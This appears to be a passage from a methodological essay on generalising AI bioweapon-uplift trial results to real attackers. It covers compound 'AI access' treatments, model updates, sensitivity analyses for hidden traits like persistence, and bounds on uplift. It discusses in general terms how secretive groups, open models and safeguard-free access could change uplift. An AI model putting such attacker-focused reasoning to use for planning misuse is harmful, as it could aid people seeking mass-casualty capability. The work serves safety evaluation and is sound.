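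Money and time matter partly because they limit how often an attacker can try. Zhang asks whether developers should count a model as successful if it solves a task once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The choice can greatly change the measured uplift. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with it, AI raises the chance of at least one success by 4.7 percentage points for someone who can make five attempts and by 23.3 points for someone who can make a hundred. For someone who can make 500, it adds only 0.7 points, because he would almost certainly succeed without AI. Unlike persistence, this limit does not depend on the attacker's character, so even a determined person gets only the 4.7 points if his money runs out after five attempts.

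The Active Site volunteer would be an unusual attacker. He has little training and no colleagues, but he has eight weeks of free daily access to a fully equipped laboratory. People with access to such a laboratory usually have training, and groups rich enough to build one can usually find someone who does. A student who misuses a university laboratory might come close, but he would have to hide his work from everyone around him. The lone novice whom policymakers worry about probably has much worse facilities. Before applying the result to real attackers, a researcher therefore has to assume either a different person or a different laboratory, but the trial varied the people only a little and the laboratory not at all.

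### Secrecy within a group

Organization helps a group only if its members can work together. Jia and colleagues distinguish "communal" tacit knowledge, which exists in a team's shared practices and coordinated expertise, from the skills of any one person. A secret group has trouble building this communal knowledge. It can't advertise for a missing specialist, and it may keep members from knowing about each other's work so that one arrest does not expose everyone. Members separated in this way might not catch each other's mistakes.

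AI might repair some of this damage, because a member who is not allowed to consult his colleagues can ask a chatbot instead. Uplift could therefore be greater in a secretive group than in an open one. But a chatbot given only one member's part of the problem may give advice that doesn't fit the rest, and each additional member who uses commercial AI creates more messages that could expose the group.

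Histories of secret weapons programmes that ended before chatbots existed, such as that of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, are evidence only about Y⁰(attack), the results that such groups get without AI. A history may show that secrecy delayed a group by a year, but not how much of that time a chatbot would have saved. To learn that, researchers could have teams of volunteers work on a harmless task, randomly forbid members of some teams to share information with each other, and give half of each kind of team access to AI. They would have to compare results by team rather than by member, because one member's AI access affects what the others can do.

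### Different treatments called "AI access"

The conditions of a real attack also affect what the treatment is. The transport formula requires consistency, which fails if "AI access" means something different for attackers than for trial volunteers. Statisticians call a treatment with several versions a compound treatment. Here the versions could differ in the model, its safeguards, the user's training and the user's hours of access.

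| Version of AI access | Uplift | Share of volunteers | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial models, safeguards off | 6 points | 100% | 10% |
| Best commercial models, safeguards on | 2 points | 0% | 40% |
| Downloaded open model | 4 points | 0% | 50% |

The trial finds an uplift of 6 points. For attackers, the average is 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.4 points. More generally,

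attackers' uplift = Σₖ (uplift from version k among attackers who use it) × (share of attackers who use version k)

If every version gave everyone the same uplift, it would not matter which versions attackers use. Otherwise, researchers need a trial result for each version and some idea of the mix attackers use. They also have to assume that volunteers assigned to a version gain as much as attackers who chose it. This assumption could easily be false, because people who can run an open model on their own computer are probably better at using AI than those who can't.

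Treatment also varied among the Active Site volunteers. Their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments used to measure text), and Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. These additions did not invalidate the comparison between the arms, because everyone in the AI arm got the new models at the same time. Paskov and colleagues explain that a trial with a shared update measures the effect of a changing system over a particular period. Updates that reach only some participants are a bigger problem, and companies often make them without telling anyone.

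Of the nine problems that Paskov and colleagues list, they consider only changing model versions specific to language models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but attackers can switch to a better model the day it comes out. Researchers running an eight-week trial therefore have to choose between testing a single model that may already be out of date and accepting a less clear result by letting participants use whatever models are available at the time.

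The people who run a trial can also influence how participants use AI. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that a trial meant to measure a model's maximum effect should use people who are trained in AI or already familiar with it, but attackers may have had no such training. Many interviewees found that participants used AI less than researchers expected, though some warned of overuse. Volunteers who know they are in an AI study might ask a chatbot about things they would otherwise look up.

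Participants also know whether they have AI, so the measured uplift includes the effect of their expectations. In the Active Site trial, participants in the AI arm became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI was helping, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped. An attacker who has read alarming news stories about AI might start with higher expectations than participants in either arm. He might put more effort into working with it, or trust it when he should not.

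### Advice from 2025 and 2026 models

Even if attackers used AI exactly as the volunteers did, they would be using later models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make. This evidence covers only the quality of the advice, because no new volunteers have tried to follow it in a laboratory.

By a rough calculation, one such mistake could have halved the AI arm's success rate in the cloning task. Of the 60 people in that arm who reached the step of choosing materials and a method, 29 made a workable choice, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. If better advice had led all 60 to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the arm's success rate from 16% to 32%. Cloning was the only one of the five tasks in which the AI arm did worse than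 the internet arm, and better advice might have reversed that result.

The 41% is probably too high for the others, because people who made the right choice despite poor advice may have been more capable or more careful than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound on the success rate. The calculation also leaves out the 17 people who never reached that step, though a better model might have helped some of them. It changes only the advice at one point in one task and keeps the comparison group's tools as they were in 2025.

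One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task now, which a trial measures, with how well they will use it after a few more years of practice with a model that has already been released. Safety decisions depend on the latter. Another pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun an uplift study like a benchmark, because each new model needs a new group of volunteers.

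Researchers can update part of the Active Site trial's result more cheaply by putting the volunteers' old questions from the chat logs to a new model and having experts grade the answers. This works best for the first question in a conversation, because later questions followed from the old model's answers, and a better answer would have led the volunteer to ask something else.

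## How far unmeasured differences could shift the estimate

Researchers will never measure every trait that distinguishes attackers from volunteers, but they can work out how large an error a missing trait would cause. The formula given earlier for a yes-or-no trait applies to people with the same measured traits. Deriving it shows how to extend it to attackers as a whole.

### The error from one hidden trait

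Let U be 1 for people with a hidden trait, say high persistence, and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that U is the only thing missing from X, so that volunteers and attackers who match on both X and U gain the same from AI on average. For people with measured traits x, write

- q₁(x) for the share of volunteers who are highly persistent, and q₀(x) for the share of attackers who are
- g(x) for the average uplift of people with low persistence
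- m(x) for the number of points by which highly persistent people's uplift exceeds g(x).

Volunteers' average uplift at x is g(x) + q₁(x) × m(x), which is what the trial estimates. Attackers' average uplift at x is g(x) + q₀(x) × m(x). Subtracting one from the other removes g(x) and leaves (q₀(x) − q₁(x)) × m(x). The transport formula averages over attackers' measured traits, so this gap has to be averaged in the same way. With p(x) again standing for the share of attackers with traits x,

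attackers' true uplift − transported estimate = Σₓ (q₀(x) − q₁(x)) × m(x) × p(x)

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) proves the same result for traits measured on a numerical scale, using differences between group averages instead of differences between shares. The proof requires the assumption that uplift changes linearly with the trait. A yes-or-no trait doesn't need that assumption because it has only two values, and a straight line always fits two points.

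In the invented trial of 1,000 volunteers, the transported estimate was 9.5 points. Suppose that, at both levels of laboratory experience, 30% of volunteers and 70% of attackers are highly persistent.

| | Uplift with high persistence | Uplift with low persistence | Volunteers' average | Attackers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory experience | 11 points | 1 point | 4 points | 8 points |
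| Laboratory experience | 29 points | 9 points | 15 points | 23 points |

Half of the attackers have laboratory experience, so their true average uplift is 15.5 points. The error formula gives the same gap, 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 6 points. The trial would show uplifts of 4 and 15 points whether or not persistence mattered, so a researcher would have no warning of the error.

The volunteers' unadjusted average was 6.2 points, which is 9.3 points too low. Adjusting for experience still removed about a third of that error.

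The formula averages a product, so the error depends on how the hidden difference is spread across experience levels. Suppose the share of highly persistent people is higher among attackers than among trial participants, by 60 percentage points for the inexperienced and 20 for the experienced. The average difference is still 40 points, but the error is 5 points. If the two figures are swapped, the error is 7 points, because the larger difference is now among the experienced, for whom persistence matters more.

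A trait that is rare among volunteers can cause a much larger error. Suppose that one in 25 inexperienced volunteers has a trait that means they are certain to fail without AI and certain to succeed with it, and that AI does nothing for the others. The volunteers' average uplift is then 4 points, as in the trial. If every inexperienced attacker has the trait, their uplift is 100 points. This case is absurd, but the trial's results don't exclude it. Narrowing the range requires information from outside the trial.

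### Assuming values for a missing trait

A sensitivity analysis recalculates an estimate under a range of assumptions about what is missing. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues, 2016) covers two situations. In one, researchers measured a trait in the trial but have no data on it in the target population. They can then use the trial to estimate how the trait changes the effect, and only have to supply a range for the trait's average in the target population.

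Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a trial of a programme to help people in drug and alcohol treatment stop smoking. The programme cut smoking by about ten cigarettes a day, but it worked less well for people with more severe cigarette addiction. Trial participants' addiction scores averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect among similar people across the United States, but their survey data on 934 people did not include addiction scores. When they raised the assumed national average from 3 to 5, the estimated reduction fell from 9.9 cigarettes a day to 5.1. The confidence intervals at both ends excluded zero, so they could conclude that the programme works without knowing the missing average.

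An uplift trial that gave every volunteer a good persistence test would be in the same position. In the invented example, the attackers' uplift would be 5 points if none of them were highly persistent and 20 if all of them were. A developer that considers 12 points unacceptable would have to ask whether more than about 47% of attackers are highly persistent. Experts on extremism could discuss that more easily than whether exchangeability holds, but the trial would have to be large.

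If nobody measured the trait in either group, the analyst must supply two numbers:

- how much the uplift changes for each standard deviation of the trait
- how many standard deviations apart the two groups' averages are.

In the example these are about 6.9 points and 0.87, which multiply to the error of 6 points. The method requires the hidden trait to be unrelated to the measured effect modifiers and to account for all the effect modification they miss. If experienced people tended to be more persistent, adjusting for experience would already have corrected for some of the difference in persistence. The analyst should then supply numbers only for the part of persistence that experience does not predict.

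An analyst who does not want to name exact values can set upper limits instead. If any hidden trait changes uplift by at most 20 points, and its prevalence among attackers differs from that in the trial by at most 40 percentage points, the error is at most 8 points and the attackers' uplift lies between 1.5 and 17.5. The range is reliable only if the limits are high enough. In simulations by Asiaee and colleagues that ignored sampling error, the range never contained the true effect when the limit on effect modification was too low, and always contained it once the limit reached the true value.

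Sometimes the trait is missing only from the trial. For example, court records might show how many attackers had military training, but no one asked the volunteers about it. The analyst would know how common the trait is among attackers but have to guess how much it changes uplift. *Causal effect on a target population* (2021) examines each of these patterns and proves that filling in a partly missing trait by linear prediction cannot replace a sensitivity analysis.

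In the invented example, 30% of volunteers at each level of laboratory experience are highly persistent. A researcher who used this relationship to predict attackers' persistence from their experience would therefore predict 30% for attackers too, and her estimate would stay at 9.5 points.

### Assuming the size of the gap

Attackers may differ from volunteers in many unmeasured ways at once, and nobody may be able to list them. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, therefore ask the analyst to supply the size of the total gap between the groups and leave its causes open. Among people with measured traits x, let

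- u(0, x) be volunteers' success rate without AI minus attackers' success rate without AI
- u(1, x) be the same difference with AI
- δ(x) = u(1, x) − u(0, x), which equals volunteers' uplift minus attackers' uplift.

The attackers' average uplift is then the transported estimate minus the average of δ(x) over attackers' measured traits. In the persistence example, δ is −4 points without laboratory experience and −8 with it. Its average is −6, so the attackers' average uplift is 9.5 − (−6) = 15.5 points. This correction requires only δ, but estimating attackers' success rates also requires u(0, x).

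Dahabreh and colleagues tried the method on the hepatitis C trial mentioned earlier. They carried the drug's effect on platelet counts from one research centre to another, with fewer than 100 usable patients at each, and let δ vary from −60 to +60 units. They chose this range partly because average results had differed among the trial's ten centres by up to about 40 units with the drug and 56 without it. The estimated effect kept its sign unless δ was below about −25 or −30.

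An uplift researcher would find it harder to choose a range for δ, because there are few trials, they use different tasks, and none includes an attacker. She could look at how much uplift varies between kinds of volunteers, but attackers may differ from volunteers by more than that. However, δ can include more than traits. If she defines it as volunteers' uplift in the trial minus attackers' uplift in a real attack, it also covers the effects of bad equipment and fear of arrest. A single number for so many influences is difficult to defend, but critics can see it and propose another.

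The method suits outcomes without a natural limit better than success rates, as Dahabreh and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented trial, inexperienced volunteers succeed 10% of the time without AI. Setting u(0, x) to 15 points for that group would mean attackers succeed −5% of the time, so the analyst has to exclude impossible combinations herself.

### Benchmarking against measured traits

Both of these approaches let the analyst pick almost any number. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, objects to this and proposes quantities with fixed limits. The method applies to estimates that weight the volunteers to resemble the target population. If w is the weight a volunteer received, scaled to average 1, the error from leaving out a trait is

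error = ρ × √(var(w) × R² / (1 − R²) × σ²)

- R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the missing trait. It lies between 0 and 1.
- ρ is the correlation between the mistakes in the weights and people's individual uplift. It lies between −1 and 1, and the data often allow a somewhat narrower range.
- σ² is the variance of individual uplift. Nobody can observe it, but the success rates in the two arms set an upper limit on it.

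In the persistence example, var(w) is about 0.56 and R² about 0.68. If AI never ruins an attempt, σ is about 0.24. The true ρ is about −0.23, which makes the estimate 6 points too low. For an analyst who knew everything except ρ, the largest possible error would be about 26 points, so the attackers' uplift could be as high as 35 points. Fixed limits therefore guarantee a finite range, but it may be too wide to be useful.

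Huang narrows the range by benchmarking, which uses a measured trait to judge how much a hidden one might matter. In the invented trial, leaving out laboratory experience would move the estimate from 9.5 points to 6.2, a shift of 3.3. A hidden trait would have to shift the estimate 1.8 times as much as laboratory experience does to cause the error of 6 points, but only three quarters as much to push the attackers' uplift over a limit of 12 points. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) calls this kind of comparison the "minimum relative effect modifying strength".

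Benchmarking works best when the measured traits are the important ones. Huang's example is a job-training programme whose effect on women's earnings has to be carried over from Omaha to 15 other sites. Unmeasured differences in motivation were a concern, but researchers had data on education and past earnings, which probably reflect motivation to some extent. If these account for most of the difference in motivation between sites, leaving out motivation shifts the estimate only slightly.

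For attackers, the only available benchmarks may be demographic traits such as age, which may have almost nothing to do with how well someone uses a chatbot. Suppose leaving out age moves the uplift estimate by 0.2 points. A hidden trait would have to matter 30 times as much as age to cause an error of 6 points, but if age barely matters, a trait that important would not be unusual. Traits like age also can't be used to estimate the effect of conditions that were the same for every volunteer. I would therefore trust a benchmark for attackers only if it used a trait already known to change uplift.

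### Bounds that need no exchangeability

We can set limits on the attackers' uplift without assuming anything about how they resemble volunteers. Let b be the attackers' success rate without AI. Their success rate with AI lies between 0 and 1, so their uplift lies between −b and 1 − b. If b is 20%, AI could lower their success rate by at most 20 percentage points or raise it by at most 80.

This range is always 100 points wide. A larger trial cannot narrow it because the calculation uses no trial data. If b is also unknown, the uplift could be anything from −100 to 100 points.

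If AI never turns a success into a failure, the attackers' uplift cannot be negative, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 1 − b. If b is 20%, the range is 0 to 80 percentage points.

Knowledge of attackers can lower the upper limit. Suppose investigators are confident that 60% of attackers would fail whatever a chatbot told them, for instance because they could never get the materials. At most 40% can then succeed with AI, so with a b of 20% the uplift is at most 20 points. This limit is much tighter and still does not assume that attackers resemble volunteers. It does assume that AI cannot help attackers overcome the obstacle, which investigators would have to check for each new model.

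### Does AI ever ruin an attempt?

Novices often don't know when a chatbot is wrong, which weakens the case for assuming that AI never hurts. That case rests on people being able to ignore the chatbot, since someone who uses it only when it helps can't end up worse off.

The Active Site trial gives some reason for doubt. Hong and colleagues report that volunteers with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than volunteers without it, but asked for the correct materials at similar rates. Some volunteers who followed the models' wrong advice might have found the right answer in a textbook, but there is no way to identify them.

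A trial's success rates put only loose limits on how many people AI helps and how many it harms. In the cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet arm and 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded. If these rates are exact, AI may have harmed nobody and helped 13.6% of the volunteers succeed who would otherwise have failed. At the other extreme, it may have helped all 44.7% who would have failed without it and caused the failure of all 31.2% who failed with it. The average uplift is the same in both cases.

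The lower limit of zero still holds if AI ruins a few attempts, because it requires only that AI does not harm attackers' chances on average. That is plausible for most attackers, who can stop using a chatbot that keeps misleading them. It is less plausible for attackers who trust the chatbot completely or whom its operator reports to the police. An analyst who is unsure can replace the zero with −h, where h is the largest share of attackers she thinks might fail with AI but would have succeeded without it. If h is 5% and b is 20%, the range is −5 to 80 percentage points.

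### Is a trial's result an upper or a lower bound?

People who accept that a trial's uplift differs from the attackers' uplift often still claim to know which is larger. Some treat the trial result as an upper bound, because the volunteers worked under favourable conditions. Others treat it as a lower bound, because attackers have more time and commitment and because models keep improving.

The term "upper bound" causes some of the confusion. Hong and colleagues use it for the top of their credible interval, which applies only to people like the volunteers.

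The gap between a transported estimate and the attackers' uplift today is the sum of three changes, made one after another:

- replacing the volunteers with attackers who have the same measured traits, but who work in the trial's laboratory with the trial's models
- moving those attackers to the conditions of a real attack
- giving them today's models.

The transported estimate is an upper bound if these changes sum to zero or less, and a lower bound if they sum to zero or more. Each side mostly discusses the changes that support its conclusion.

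### Testing the upper-bound argument

The trial conditions were favourable, including a fully equipped laboratory and disabled safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues also made some tasks simpler than their real counterparts and split the workflow into separate tasks that participants never had to combine into one project. They warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a working laboratory.

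This suggests that attackers would succeed less often than volunteers. Treating the trial's uplift as an upper bound for attackers also requires assuming that harder conditions reduce the success rate with AI by at least as many percentage points as the rate without it. Suppose 55% of people with good equipment succeed without AI and 69% succeed with it. With makeshift equipment, the rates might be 5% and 25%, because AI helps people improvise. Both rates fall sharply, but uplift rises from 14 percentage points to 20.

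Favourable conditions can even hide uplift. In the cell culture task, 55.3% of volunteers succeeded without AI, so AI could not have raised the success rate by more than 44.7 percentage points. Where only 5% succeed without AI, it could raise the rate by up to 95 points.

A better argument for an upper bound uses the success rate with AI. Uplift is that rate minus the rate without AI, so it can't exceed the rate with AI. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. If attackers with AI would succeed no more often than that, their uplift is at most 5.2 percentage points, whatever their success rate without AI. Allowing for chance raises the limit to about 13 points, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval.

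This argument assumes that attackers are no more successful with AI than the volunteers were, whatever effect conditions have on uplift. That assumption is believable for an untrained person with a makeshift laboratory and mid-2025 models, but not for a trained biologist, who might succeed more than 5.2% of the time without AI. It is also less believable with better models, which could raise the success rate of untrained people too.

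### Testing the lower-bound argument

Some attackers plausibly have more time and commitment than the volunteers, since the trial limited volunteers' hours. But for the trial to understate these attackers' uplift, time and commitment must increase uplift, not just the chance of success. In the earlier model of repeated attempts, uplift rose with persistence up to a point and then fell.

Judging by the Active Site results, extra time seems likely to reduce uplift on easy tasks and increase it on hard ones. In the cell culture task, where the AI arm succeeded sooner, extra weeks would probably have let more of the internet arm catch up. On the harder tasks, people with AI had usually progressed further but had not finished more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, in which case a longer trial would have found more uplift.

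The strongest support for treating the trial estimate as a lower bound is that models have improved. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled volunteers. Hong and colleagues also say their results shouldn't be treated as a worst case, because there are newer systems built specifically for biology and tools that could make models easier to use. If uplift is measured against an internet without AI, better advice should increase it for people who can get that advice, though no laboratory trial has tested this yet.

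Even if a trial gave a lower bound on attackers' uplift, the bound might not be informative. The observed uplift on the three core tasks was −1.4 points, and a government would learn almost nothing from knowing that attackers gain at least −1.4 points.

So neither side can establish its bound by listing differences. The direction may be clear for a narrowly defined attacker, such as an untrained person who works alone, has poor equipment and uses only commercial models with safeguards. For attackers in general, the three changes probably differ in sign, and nobody has measured their sizes.

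### Comparing trial controls with attackers who had no AI

Researchers can check one part of exchangeability using the outcomes of attacks attempted before chatbots existed. Those attackers had no AI, and investigators know how some of their attempts ended. Dahabreh and colleagues note in their tutorial that researchers can use outcome data from a target population, when such data exist, to evaluate their assumptions.

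To run the check, the researcher takes the success rate of the volunteers without AI at each x, averages these rates over the attackers' measured traits, and compares the result with the attackers' actual success rate. In the invented trial, the predicted rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The difference between the predicted and actual rates estimates the average of u(0, x), but gives no information about δ(x), the difference in uplift.

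The table shows how the check can mislead in both directions. The persistence example now also assumes that persistence doesn't affect success without AI, perhaps because it only helps people get correct answers out of a chatbot. The other row repeats the earlier example of steady hands among people without laboratory experience.

| Hidden trait | Success without AI, predicted and actual | Result of the check | Uplift, transported and true |
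|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, which changes only the effect of AI | 20% and 20% | Pass | 9.5 and 15.5 points |
| Steady hands, which add the same amount with and without AI | 10% and 15% | Fail | 4 and 4 points |

Passing the check is still mildly encouraging, because many traits that change the effect of AI, such as skill, probably also affect success without it, so a large difference in one of them would often make the check fail. But differences can cancel out. Attackers who are more skilled than volunteers but have worse equipment might match the predicted 20% success rate without AI exactly, and still gain much more or much less from AI.

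If the check fails, the attackers' success rates do not follow from the trial, and the choice of scale matters. Suppose the attackers' actual rate was 35%, and their rates at both levels of experience were 1.75 times the volunteers'. If uplift in percentage points is the same for both groups at each level, the attackers' average uplift is still 9.5 points. If the risk ratios are the same instead, it is about 16.6 points. The two assumptions cannot both be true, and the check does not show which one is false.

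Small numbers make either result hard to interpret. If records covered ten comparable attackers and two had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 3% to 56%. That range would be consistent with the prediction of 20%, but also with predictions of 5% and 50%. Chance can also make a sound assumption look wrong. In the hepatitis C example, Dahabreh and colleagues found that the transported results differed considerably from those of the target centre's own randomized patients, but much of the difference disappeared once they adjusted for chance imbalances between that centre's treatment groups.

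The historical records are also a biased sample. Police and journalists learn about attackers who succeed, get caught or injure themselves, but seldom about people who try for a month and give up. Leaving out those failures makes attackers look more successful than they were. Most records also describe whole attacks, so a researcher would have to find cases where investigators established how far the attacker got with comparable laboratory work. There may be very few such cases.
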